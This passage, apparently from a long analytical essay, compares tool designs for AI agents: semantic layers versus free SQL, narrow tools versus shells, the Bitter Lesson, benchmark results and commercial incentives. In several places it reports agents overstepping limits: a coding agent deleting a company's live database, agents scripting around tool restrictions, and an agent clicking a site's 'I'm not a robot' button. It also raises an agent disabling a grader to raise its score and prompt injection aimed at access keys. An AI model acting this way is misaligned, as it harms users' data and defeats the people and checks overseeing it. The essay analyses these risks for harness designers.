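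The final scores also overstate the semantic layer's accuracy, because the AI model designed the new tables to answer these 11 questions. A new question may not have been modelled, and the layer's accuracy on it will be zero until somebody models it. Running each question 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, but the test still covers only 11 questions. A rival company has already equalled the best result. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 from a system that does not need a hand-built semantic layer.

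The stronger argument for a semantic layer is that it gives the user an error message when it lacks a metric or a join. Free SQL can attempt any question, and a wrong query may return a believable number. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* similarly argues that when free SQL answers one of the three difficult questions correctly, this shows that the model happened to write the right query, not that it could tell when to refuse.

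Ganz and Perigaud overstate their case when they claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data, because their guarantee applies only if the model picks the right metric and grouping. If the shop's layer has both `orders_placed` and `orders_delivered`, the model can choose the wrong one and get a valid answer to a different question. Sonnet 4.6 got about four of its 220 final answers wrong, and in a preliminary test Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on questions the layer could express.

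### Definitions as advice and as a limit

The dbt experiment changes two things at once, because the semantic layer both supplies definitions and prevents the model from writing any other query. A developer can provide the definitions without the restriction by putting them in a document and letting the model write SQL freely.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) tested Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail company. Each model answered once with only the database schema and once with the schema and a short document of business definitions. The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, and the three models performed about equally well with it. Cube, which sells a semantic layer, presents the study as its own in *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable*. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that written definitions help,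 though it doesn't show how much the paid product would add.

*GROUND* (2026) treats the semantic layer both as information for the model to read and as rules that software applies to the model's query. The properties that software could enforce were the same for every model and in every run, but recognising an undefined metric or deciding to ask the user what they meant still depended on the model. For example, a shop's software could ensure that revenue always subtracts refunds, but not that the agent notices when "last month" is ambiguous.

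### Which interface suits which task

A shell has the clearest advantage when a job involves several applications and file formats, or when the agent has to run code to see whether it works. At the shop, this might mean comparing a carrier's PDF invoices with a spreadsheet and the order database, then writing a report on the differences. Designing a narrow tool for every step would be tedious, and the right steps depend on what the agent finds. The shell should still run in isolation, with read-only access to the orders. If the job only involves requests to one web service, a flexible request tool may work just as well and cost less.

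Raw SQL is the better choice when the data is already in a well-organised database and people ask questions nobody planned for. If a manager wants to know which customers ordered in August but not in September, the agent should run a SQL query from a read-only account. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the developer can add a second way to check it, which roughly doubles token use.

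A constrained query tool is better for figures that people use repeatedly and need to agree on, such as monthly revenue or the share of late deliveries. Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the semantic layer where accuracy matters and falling back on free SQL for exploration. For that to be safe, the shop's agent would have to tell the manager which method produced each number.

The SQL experiments only involved reading data, so they don't support letting an agent issue refunds through a general-purpose tool. The closest evidence on changing records comes from the ServiceNow study's 126 tasks that involved creating records in ERPNext. The seven tools were sufficient for these tasks. Averaged over four models, agents with those tools succeeded 64.9% of the time and terminal agents 64.1%, but the terminal agents used nearly twice as many tokens. The shop's three tools are also sufficient for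 its refund requests, so a shell would be unlikely to handle them better.

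## The bitter-lesson argument against hand-built interfaces

Some developers would choose a shell even for jobs that a few narrow tools handle equally well. They expect the next model to need less help, and they don't want to build an interface that will soon be out of date. They usually cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### Sutton's essay

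*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program only by adding what people know about the problem. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it then outperform those built on human knowledge. Sutton names two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing power: search, in which a program works through a huge number of possibilities, and learning.

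Sutton gives four cases. The program that defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen. Modern neural networks have replaced those programs and keep only a few general design ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image.

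Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a program, which always helps in the short term. Later, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He advises researchers to build in only the methods a program can use to discover things, not what people have already discovered.

"The Bitter Lesson" has no measurements, and Sutton picked the cases himself, so it is better read as an experienced researcher's generalisation than as a law. It also doesn't mention tools, interfaces or permissions.

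### From learning methods to tools

Developers who apply the essay to agents have to add an argument of their own:

1. A narrow tool encodes its designer's belief about something the model cannot do alone.
2. Models improve, so these beliefs go out of date.
3. An outdated tool holds the model back, or at least costs upkeep for no benefit.
4. A shell encodes no such belief, so it remains useful as models improve.

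Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the first two premises about harnesses in general and gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early when it detected that its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's developers made the harness clear the window and start again. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, and the resets became "dead weight". The reminders in Claude Code's old to-do tool illustrate the third premise, since later models followed them too rigidly. Vercel drew a similar conclusion from its work on d0 and advised developers to build for future models.

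Gregor Zunic, co-founder of the browser-automation company Browser Use, goes further in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*. He argues that every helper function, such as `click()` or `scroll()`, is an abstraction the designer decided the model needed, and a constraint the model has to work around. His company's first version had thousands of lines of such code. The new harness has about 600 lines and gives the model direct access to the low-level protocol through which programs control the Chrome browser. When an agent needed to upload a file and found no function for it, it added one to the harness's helper file and continued the task.

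Zunic reports several successes like this but doesn't compare success rates between the old and new versions. The upload example also shows that the agent still needed helper functions, since it immediately wrote the one that was missing. Zunic says he had earlier advised starting with the largest possible range of actions and then restricting it, so even he saw a place for restrictions.

Deleting parts of a harness on principle can also make an agent worse. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built a harness in which one agent planned an application, a second wrote it in stages, and a third tested it. With Opus 4.5, the harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a working game, while the single agent's game ignored the player's input. He first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically, but could not reproduce its performance, so he then removed one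 component at a time. With Opus 4.6, he could drop the division into stages, but the planner was still useful. The tester was no longer needed for easier tasks, but it still helped with those near the limit of the model's ability.

### SWE-agent and its 100-line successor

The usual evidence for the argument is a pair of coding agents from the same research group. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) argued that the Linux shell is designed for people and that language models need their own interface. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and search commands that returned at most 50 results. An `edit` command replaced a range of lines, showed the model the new version, and rejected the change if an automatic check found a serious error.

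They tested parts of this interface on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems that an agent solves by changing a project's code until its tests pass.

| Interface for GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No automatic check on edits | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows whole files | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
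| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |

The `edit` command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a standard text-editing command that is awkward for multi-line changes and gives no feedback. But even a weak model did worse with the search tool that showed one result at a time than with no special search tool, because it tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

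Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more problems than the shell agent. In that comparison, SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt and the shell agent did not. The advantage is 7.0 points if both agents get an example and 9.0 if neither does. Either gap is still large for a model that solved so few problems.

In July 2025, the group released the bash-only mini-SWE-agent. According to SWE-bench's news page, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The project's later description, *The 100 line AI agent that solves GitHub issues & more*, gives a figure above 74%. The developers say they emphasized special tools heavily in 2024, but that more capable models no longer need much special tooling.

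The developers built both systems, so they are well placed to judge. But the model, the interface and the set of problems all changed between the 18% and the 65%. The rise shows that better models more than made up for any performance lost to the plain interface. It doesn't show how much a good interface would add to one of the newer models. To find that out, someone would have to run the same new model with both interfaces. The public ranking doesn't settle the question either, because SWE-bench runs every model in the same minimal bash setup to compare the models. The developers themselves describe their aim as an agent that works "nearly as well" as SWE-agent.

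The benchmark is also less trustworthy than it seemed in 2025. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This could matter a great deal here, because a model that can reproduce a fix from its training data needs little help finding the right file, and finding files was one of the main things SWE-agent's interface helped with.

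Even perfect scores would be little evidence for or against replacing narrow tools with a shell, because SWE-agent was built on top of the shell and its model could also run ordinary Linux commands. The comparison was between a shell with extra commands and one without them, so neither interface limited what the agent was allowed to do.

### Schmid's change of mind

Philipp Schmid, a developer who regularly rebuilds an agent harness to see what he can delete, used to argue that coding agents should use small dedicated tools instead of shell commands such as `cat` and `sed`. He reasoned that a careless command could flood the context window, return an unhelpful error or damage a file through a misplaced quotation mark. In September 2026 he reversed his position. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes how he removed every tool except bash and a viewer for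 images and other media. He compared this setup on the same coding tasks with one that had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, and found that the bash setup's performance was "on par or better".

He did not publish scores or specify the model or the number of tasks, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or whether chance explains it. The result is still plausible, because adding narrow tools to bash did not detectably raise scores in the 2026 controlled study of office work.

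One of Schmid's examples shows how a tool can become unnecessary. The model has to change a function and everything that calls it, across four files. It writes a short Python script that counts how often each piece of old code appears and stops before changing anything if a count is wrong. After the edit, it runs the project's formatter, error checkers and tests. In 2024, Yang and colleagues had to build a check on edits into the interface, whereas here the model writes its own check for the specific change it is making.

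Schmid's harness has only two tools left, but it keeps some of the old protections. It cuts long output, reports how each command ended, and enforces limits the model can't override on file paths, network access and destructive actions. He would still add a browser tool, because it can click, wait for a page to load and return a screenshot in one call. He kept the media viewer because a shell returns only text, so even a more capable model would need another way to see images. Schmid calls the result the Bitter Lesson applied to harness design, but he deleted only the tools that had stopped helping and moved the restrictions elsewhere.

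### Bash as a hand-built interface

The fourth premise is the weakest. Bash was made for people typing at a terminal, and it reflects its designers' decisions about what a command looks like and how errors appear. Anthropic acknowledges that bash wasn't designed for agents but recommends it because Claude knows how to use it and keeps getting better at it. That is a good practical reason, but it repeats the argument from training, so a developer shouldn't count it twice.

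Bash also differs from the winning methods in Sutton's essay. More computing power let a chess program search more deeply, but it doesn't change bash; the improvement comes from the model. A better model can also make better use of narrow tools, for example by picking the right metric more often when it calls `get_metric`. An interface should therefore be judged by whether it prevents a better model from doing better work. A catalogue with no way to run tests does, and a search command that shows one match at a time might, but a well-designed `edit` command next to a shell probably doesn't.

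A better defence of bash is that very general interfaces tend to last. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes this point about operating systems, where the same `read()` command works on a disk from the 1970s and on a modern drive. Anthropic wanted the same durability for its hosted agents, so it defined a tool call as something that takes a name and an input and returns text. That interface is just as general as a shell, but it works equally well for a sandbox and for `refund_shipping`. Developers can therefore build an agent system to last without giving the model a shell.

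### An automated search that started from bash

Sutton doesn't recommend simply removing structure. He wants general methods, rather than researchers, to find the structure that works. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested something close to this. They started with an agent that had only bash and let other agents improve its harness over ten rounds. All of the agents used GPT-5.4. Each round worked as follows:

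1. The coding agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. A second agent read the records and reported why attempts had failed or succeeded.
3. A third agent changed the harness. For each change, it had to name the evidence, the tasks it expected to fix and the tasks it might break.
4. The next round's results showed whether the predictions were right, and the system reversed changes that hadn't worked.

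The search could edit the system prompt, the tools, the agent's long-term memory and the middleware, which is code that the harness runs at set points in the loop. After about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues then added the main parts to the original agent one at a time:

| Version | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
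|---|---|---|---|
| Bash only | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| With the new tool | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| With everything | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Tools were among the parts that helped, so plain bash was not the best interface even for a strong model in 2026. But the new tool the search produced is still a shell, not a catalogue of narrow tools. The 1,364 lines of code around it look at files near each command and show the model hints about what the task requires, so the result supports improving a shell more than replacing one.

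The new tool also did worse on hard tasks, because a built-in guard ended the work too early. An automated search can evidently build a mistaken assumption into a tool, just as a human designer can. The tool's overall gain was small, at 3.3 percentage points. If each version had two attempts per task, that is six more successes in 178 attempts, which could easily be chance. The memory, a list of 12 lessons about unusual cases, produced a larger gain.

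The comparison with Codex probably makes the new harness look better than it is, because the search chose its changes using the same 89 tasks that produced the final score. SWE-bench Verified is the better test, because the search never used it. The bash-only agent scored 75.2% on it and the improved agent 75.6%, a difference of two problems in 500, though the improved agent used 12% fewer tokens. Because both agents ran the same model on the same problems, this is the closest thing to the missing comparison between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. The result suggests that extra structure now adds very little to scores on this kind of task, although a harness tuned for SWE-bench might do better.

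Lin and colleagues also tried the improved harness with other models on Terminal-Bench 2. Three models from other companies gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 at its other two reasoning settings. Lin and colleagues think stronger models can work out much of what the harness supplies, which fits the second premise. They acknowledge that the harness's time and step limits suited the one setting they had tuned it for, so differences in ability may not be the whole explanation.

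If a search like this becomes routine, developers could repeat it for each new model, and outdated tools would be less of a problem. Developers would still need to check the results, because the agent making the changes predicted only 11.1% of the tasks its changes broke.

Lin and colleagues also restricted that agent. It could write only inside the harness's folder, and could not change the grading software, switch to another model or raise the reasoning budget. They added these limits because an agent told to raise a score could take a shortcut, such as disabling the grader. A more capable agent would be better at finding such shortcuts, so a better model is no reason to remove the limits.

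### Tools that aid ability and tools that limit authority

The chess program that beat Kasparov searched an enormous number of moves, but only legal ones. In Sutton's account, knowledge of how to play well proved unnecessary. The rules of chess never became outdated, and removing them would not have improved the program's play.

A narrow tool can contain both checks that compensate for a model's weaknesses and checks that enforce business rules. SWE-agent's check on edits helped a model that often broke code, and a model that writes its own checks may not need it. `refund_shipping` checks that the fee has not already been refunded because the shop doesn't pay twice, a rule it would also want for a very able human employee.

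The same tool may do both jobs. `refund_shipping` also saves the model from having to learn how the payment service works. A stronger model could read the service's documentation and write the request itself, but the shop would then have to enforce its refund rules somewhere else, such as in the payment service. Before deleting a narrow tool, a developer should ask what each part of it is for:

| Part of the harness | Why it is there | What a more capable model changes |
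|---|---|---|
| Check on edits | The model breaks code without noticing | It may become unnecessary |
| Context resets | The model stops work too early | They may become unnecessary |
| Definition of revenue | The model can't know which definition the company chose | Nothing |
| Limit of one shipping refund per order | The shop forbids a second | Nothing |
| Access key with few rights | It limits the damage if the agent misuses the key | It may protect less than before |

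The bitter-lesson argument works best for decisions about how to do a job. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own tool results, and accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model selected what to read better than the harness had. This required running code but no wider access.

Anthropic advises developers to strip down their harnesses, but in the same guide it recommends dedicated tools for controlling what an agent may do. A harness can interpret a typed call more easily than a shell command, so it can block the action, ask the user to confirm it, or keep a clear record. Anthropic suggests using such tools particularly for actions that are hard to reverse. Refunds fit that description, since the shop can't easily get the money back.

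Some limits on authority do go out of date, but unlike an outdated aid, they have to be strengthened rather than removed. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access keys, so an attacker who hid instructions in something Claude read could try to make it reveal them. Anthropic moved the keys to where Claude's code can't reach them. The more obvious fix was to give each key fewer rights, but Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited key. Such a limit gets weaker as models get better at finding ways around it, as the ServiceNow agents did when they used a permitted tool to create their own scripts.

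A defender of the argument could reply that limits on authority also rest on distrust that might become outdated. Anthropic partly agrees. In one Claude Code mode, a second copy of Claude judges whether each shell command is safe, which Anthropic says can reduce the need for dedicated tools. However, it recommends the mode only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work, and says dedicated tools may still be worth having for some high-stakes actions.

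A developer who wants to relax a limit therefore needs evidence about how often the agent does something it shouldn't. Benchmark scores don't provide that. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, and that the larger systems differ mainly in areas such as safety, error recovery and cost control. If the shop gets a better model, it can remove the tools that help the agent find late orders and see whether the agent still finds them. That test wouldn't show whether the shop should remove the limit on refunds.

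## Competition and the demand for agents that work without setup

Even a developer who finds the technical arguments weak might ship a shell because customers seem to want one. This argument mostly concerns companies that sell a general agent to the people who will use it:

1. Buyers try an agent on their own tasks, many of which the vendor did not foresee.
2. When the agent has no tool for a task, the buyer concludes that the product doesn't work.
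3. A shell on the buyer's computer can run every program already installed there, with the logins those programs have saved.
4. A vendor that ships only narrow tools will therefore lose customers to one that ships a shell.

Freestyle's *Bash Is the API for AI Agents* (2026) states the second premise most plainly: "every missing tool becomes a product limitation." Its examples are ordinary jobs, such as unzipping an archive, stopping a stuck process or installing a package that a build turns out to need. An agent whose only relevant tool is `runTests` can report that a test failed but can't investigate why.

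The third premise depends on how command-line programs store logins. Once a programmer has signed in to `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, any command that runs under the same account can use that login. An agent with a shell can therefore open a GitHub issue straight away, while an agent that relies on an MCP server needs somebody to connect and authorise the server first. Willison (2025) quotes Peter Steinberger, who later created OpenClaw, as saying that he just names the program, and if the agent's first attempt fails, it learns the right command from the help text.

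A user's saved logins are on their own computer. A shell in a new sandbox has none of them, so somebody has to supply access keys, much as they would for an MCP server. A sandboxed shell may satisfy buyers who want an agent that can do many things, but those who want to avoid setup have more reason to choose a shell on their own machine, where a bad command can reach everything they have access to.

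### Why a short trial favours a shell

The fourth step also assumes that buyers notice missing tools more readily than they notice risk. That is plausible for a short trial. Suppose a buyer tries 20 different tasks, the narrow tools cover 80% of what the buyer might ask, and an agent with a shell does something harmful in one task out of 1,000. These numbers are made up, and the calculation treats the tasks as independent:

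```
chance of meeting a missing tool  = 1 - 0.80^20  = 98.8%
chance of seeing a harmful action = 1 - 0.999^20 =  2.0%
```

The buyer will almost certainly notice the weakness of the narrow tools but miss that of the shell. If the buyer then gives the agent 5,000 tasks a year, they should expect about five harmful actions.

The result depends heavily on how much of the work the narrow tools cover. At 99% coverage, the chance of needing a missing tool during the trial falls to 18%. The shop's support agent could plausibly reach that level because customers ask for a limited number of things. Competition therefore gives the shop little reason to add a shell. The competitive pressure to add one is also weaker where a company's security staff assess the risk before anyone buys the product.

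### What the makers of four agents say

The origins of Claude Code are the best documented. Its creator, Boris Cherny, built a small terminal program while learning to use Anthropic's programming interface. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he says this was the easiest thing to build because it needed no graphical interface. He had a separate reason for giving the model a shell. In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, an interview transcript, he says Bash was the model's first tool because he thinks it was "literally the example in our docs". When the interviewer asked whether the rise of AI code editors had pressured the team to build one, he said it had not.

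The prototype then did things Cherny had not planned. When he asked what music he was listening to, Claude wrote a script in a language he didn't know to query his music player. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, he says the program suddenly felt very useful once it could use the terminal and write code. Colleagues began using it every day. Someone in finance who didn't normally use programming tools gave it data files and asked questions about them. This supports the first premise, although Anthropic's staff used the program for free and so were not buyers in the usual sense.

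The Latent Space interview also has the best evidence that convenience can take priority over isolation. Cherny says Claude Code would ideally always run code in a Docker container, but that this is a lot of work and "most people aren't going to do it". Cat Wu, the product manager, says the team added automatic approval because many users had come to trust Claude and wanted it to edit files and run tests on its own. Cherny also says the team wants Claude Code to work without extra configuration, though he was answering a question about saved context, not the shell.

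In September 2025, Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* gave a more general reason, explaining that Claude needs the tools programmers use every day and gets them through terminal access to the user's computer. The same access made Claude useful for work other than programming. This reason concerns the agent's capabilities rather than rival products.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI as a local agent that should produce reliable software changes while working safely and efficiently on the user's machine. That statement of purpose doesn't explain the choice of a shell over narrower tools.

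Pi's creator had little commercial motive. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) says he was tired of changes to Claude Code's prompts and tools, and wanted to control everything that entered the model's context. He jokes that he chose an unsearchable name so that he would never have any users. Pi runs commands without asking permission because Zechner considers most safeguards in other agents "security theater". He argues that nobody can reliably stop an agent from leaking private data once it can read that data, run code and use the network, and that cutting off the network would make the agent mostly useless.

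Zechner adds that everybody already lets agents run without checks to get work done. He gives no figures, and "everybody" is surely too strong, but the requests for automatic approval in Claude Code support a weaker version of the claim. His claim about the network leaves out a middle option, used in Cloudflare's Code Mode, where programs have no general internet access but can still call the services the user has connected.

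Steinberger's stated motive for OpenClaw was also personal. According to Roytburg (2026), he built the prototype in an hour because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. His description of the product is closer to the market argument. *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), a United Nations University article, quotes it as "an AI that actually does things", such as sending emails and running shell commands while the owner sleeps. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger recalls watching his agent click a button labelled "I'm not a robot". The website's owner presumably put the button there to keep programs out, and a vendor would be unlikely to offer clicking it as a narrow tool.

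### Documented reasons and inferred motives

None of these statements gives a rival's shell as the reason for shipping one. Companies rarely advertise such a motive, so their silence is only weak evidence against it. In Claude Code's case, the timing also counts against it. Cherny told Platformer that coding products at the time were all code editors or extensions for them. Competition is more plausible for the agents that came after Claude Code.

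| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| People give agents tasks that nobody planned for | Documented, mostly through anecdotes from developers and their colleagues |
| Missing tools make agents fail | Documented, for example in ServiceNow's test |
| Users want fewer interruptions and less setup | Documented for Claude Code by its makers |
| Buyers reject agents that lack a shell | Inferred; Freestyle asserts something close to it without sales figures |
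| Vendors ship shells because rivals do | Inferred |

Even if the fourth claim were true, the missing tool might not be a shell. In the ServiceNow test, an agent with one flexible request tool did as well as an agent with a terminal. A vendor could test the claim directly by randomly giving trial customers the same agent with or without a shell and comparing how many go on to pay.

### Ready-made shell tools

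Commercial pressure can lead developers to use a shell even when they aren't deliberately matching a rival. A developer in a hurry tends to use whatever the model's provider supplies, and the provider supplies a shell. Cherny did this when he copied the bash example from Anthropic's documentation.

The Claude Agent SDK, a kit containing the software behind Claude Code, makes the general option even easier. It includes tools for running bash commands and for creating, editing and searching files. Anthropic suggests using it for finance agents, personal assistants and customer support, and its terms cover products that developers offer to their own customers. OpenAI sells model access in the same market and, according to Barbaste and colleagues, ships a similar kit for Codex. If the shop built its support agent with one of these kits, it would get the shell immediately but would have to write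 `refund_shipping` itself.

Advice about an agent's tools can also become simpler as people repeat it. ML6, a consultancy, summarises Anthropic's position as "bash is all you need". Anthropic's guide is more qualified. Its example email agent relies mainly on two narrow tools, `fetchInbox` and `searchEmails`, and uses bash for flexible work such as searching a PDF attachment.

A developer can also turn the shell off, using Anthropic's settings to allow or block named tools. The kit makes a shell convenient, but how strongly that convenience affects products depends on how many developers change those settings.

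### What benchmarks reward

Benchmark rankings give developers another reason to favour general tools. SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking scores models solely by how many of its 500 software problems they solve. An agent that solves 350 of them scores 70%, even if it also deletes files that the tests don't check.

This ranking gives laboratories a reason to train models on bash, but it doesn't directly encourage vendors to put a shell in their own products, because every model on the list uses the same harness.

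Terminal-Bench is more relevant to products because it compares complete agents. Zechner ran Pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times per task, and offered the results as evidence that his minimal design works. He also pointed to Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own agent, which has only a terminal session and was performing comparably to agents with far more elaborate tools. The tasks take place in a terminal, so an agent without one is at a disadvantage. Zechner acknowledges that benchmarks don't represent real work.

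Scores like these don't reward an agent for avoiding a harmful action, and caution can even lower them. If an agent stops to ask permission during an unattended test, nobody answers, and the task may remain unfinished. Tests don't have to work this way. ServiceNow's researchers counted unrequested changes to records, and a ranking could subtract points for them.

However, vendors don't design only for rankings. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex grew from 621,000 to about 1.12 million lines of code between April and July 2026, and that the additions included a model that reviews requests for approval. A company interested only in its benchmark score would have had little reason to build the reviewing model.

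### Copying between harnesses

The best evidence that competitors influence one another comes from the eight harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined in both April and July. They found that developers, who had mostly arrived at similar designs independently, were increasingly copying one another directly. Codex adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks, which are points where a user's own program can step in, for example to block a tool call. OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format. Comments in the source code of Hermes, which the researchers added to the study in July, credit OpenCode, Codex and other agents for specific features.

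Codex can also import saved sessions from Claude Code and offers to convert Claude Code's settings. This makes switching easier, so a vendor whose agent lacks a popular feature may lose users sooner.

Imitation can spread safeguards as well as general tools. Nearly all the coding agents in the study already had shell access, and the harnesses copied other features, several of which were restrictions. The number of model developers' harnesses with a read-only planning mode rose from two to all four, and the number of systems using a model to judge requests for approval rose from one to two.

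Zechner says that OpenCode's tool definitions clearly derive from Claude Code's, with the same structure and examples. It is reasonable to infer that the shell spread partly through this kind of copying. The source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues can't confirm this, because it began after shells were already standard and didn't include interviews with the vendors' engineers about their reasons.

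### Competition over permissions and isolation

Vendors also compete to make their agents acceptable to cautious customers. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex adds written rules and approval requests to its isolation, and a company's administrators can set limits that employees can't override. Gemini CLI has four approval modes, ranging from planning only to approving everything automatically.

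Wu told Latent Space that the team worked closely with Anthropic's lawyers on Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages so that companies would feel secure letting developers use it. The tool opens only addresses that the user has supplied or that appear in pages it has already fetched. This restriction does little unless the permission settings also block shell commands such as `curl`, which could reach other addresses.

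Some companies sell restricted interfaces, such as dbt Labs' semantic layer and Code Mode, which Cloudflare offers instead of a shell. These products do specific jobs on known systems, where a vendor can foresee most requests. They show that a company can sell an agent interface without a shell, but they don't show that a general coding agent would do well without one.

Agents can also become popular without isolation. Barbaste and colleagues describe OpenCode as the dedicated coding agent with the most stars on GitHub and Hermes as the fastest-growing harness there, and neither isolates commands through the operating system. But stars are free to give, so they are a poor guide to what a company would buy.

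### Who profits from the advice

Freestyle sells virtual machines for agents, so it benefits when developers choose a shell. In an article that advertises its product, Freestyle tells buyers to check whether an environment can be copied mid-task, enlarged as the work grows, and kept running between commands, all of which its product offers. The company also benefits when developers worry about what the shell can reach. It says the vendor should put the isolation boundary below the shell and limit the agent's credentials, and it sells these protections too. In a later post comparing itself with a cheaper rival, Freestyle lists credentials held outside the sandbox among its advantages.

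Other companies also publish evidence for what they sell. Vercel and Cloudflare do this for running generated code on their platforms, and dbt Labs and Cube do it for semantic layers. Any of them may be right, but someone who doesn't sell the recommended product needs to try to reproduce their results.

Anthropic's interest is less direct. At the time of the Latent Space interview, Anthropic charged for Claude Code by use, which came to about $6 per active user per day, or $120 over 20 working days, while Cursor cost $20 a month. An agent that can do more kinds of work gives people more reasons to use it. But Anthropic doesn't necessarily earn more from a shell on any one task, since shell agents used fewer tokens than narrow-tool agents in the controlled study of office work.

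Zechner and Steinberger both began with open-source projects for their own use, so their enthusiasm is harder to attribute to sales. They are also experienced programmers who chose to run these agents on their own machines, and they would probably recognise a dangerous command sooner than the shop's support staff would.

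## Who pays when a general tool does damage

The five reasons for general tools are about what the developer saves or sells, or how often the agent succeeds. They leave out the damage from a wrong command, much of which may fall on someone else. The company that builds the agent (the builder) benefits from a shell every day, but a rare disaster may harm the people whose data the agent can reach (the users).

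### One wrong call on the shop's database

Suppose the shop's support agent misreads a date and refunds the wrong order. With narrow tools, it calls `refund_shipping("A-1042")` and the shop loses 6.90. If the agent repeated the mistake and refunded shipping on all 400 of September's orders, the shop would lose 2,760, but a daily limit inside the function would stop it much sooner.

With `execute_sql` and an account that can change the order table, one call can do this:

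```
UPDATE orders SET shipping_refunded = true;
```

The model left out the `WHERE` clause, so the database marks every order the shop has taken as refunded. No money moves, but the shop can no longer tell from the table which customers got a refund. Any program that checks this column will also reject legitimate refunds for these orders. The shop needs a backup or the payment company's records to repair the table.

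### How a builder can gain from a tool that loses money overall

Suppose a general tool saves the builder $20,000 a year compared with narrow tools, but carries a 1% chance each year of a $5 million loss. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the narrow tools carry no risk. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the general tool costs $30,000 more than it saves. But if the builder bears only a tenth of any loss, its own expected loss is $5,000 a year. It then expects a net gain of $15,000 and chooses the general tool.

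The builder may also have too little reason to pay for protection. Suppose tested backups cost $8,000 a year and reduce the possible loss from $5 million to $500,000:

| Choice | Yearly gain to the builder | Yearly gain to builder and users together |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | $0 | $0 |
| General tool | $15,000 | −$30,000 |
| General tool with tested backups | $11,500 | $7,000 |

The general tool with backups is the best choice overall, but the builder does better without the backups. The builder would pay for them only if it bore more than about 18% of the loss. If backups weren't available, it would prefer narrow tools only when it bore more than 40% of the loss.

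The example leaves out any extra work a general tool does for users. If that work is worth more than $30,000 a year to them, even the unprotected tool is worthwhile overall. Users who understood the risk could also demand a lower price, but a short trial is unlikely to reveal that risk. When a company builds an agent for its own staff, as Vercel did with d0, the company bears most of the loss, so the objection is much weaker.

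The 1% is a guess, and there is little data to replace it. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data-security products, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of agents in use.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the customer's side. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together, they describe these steps:

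1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, and ran into a problem with its credentials.
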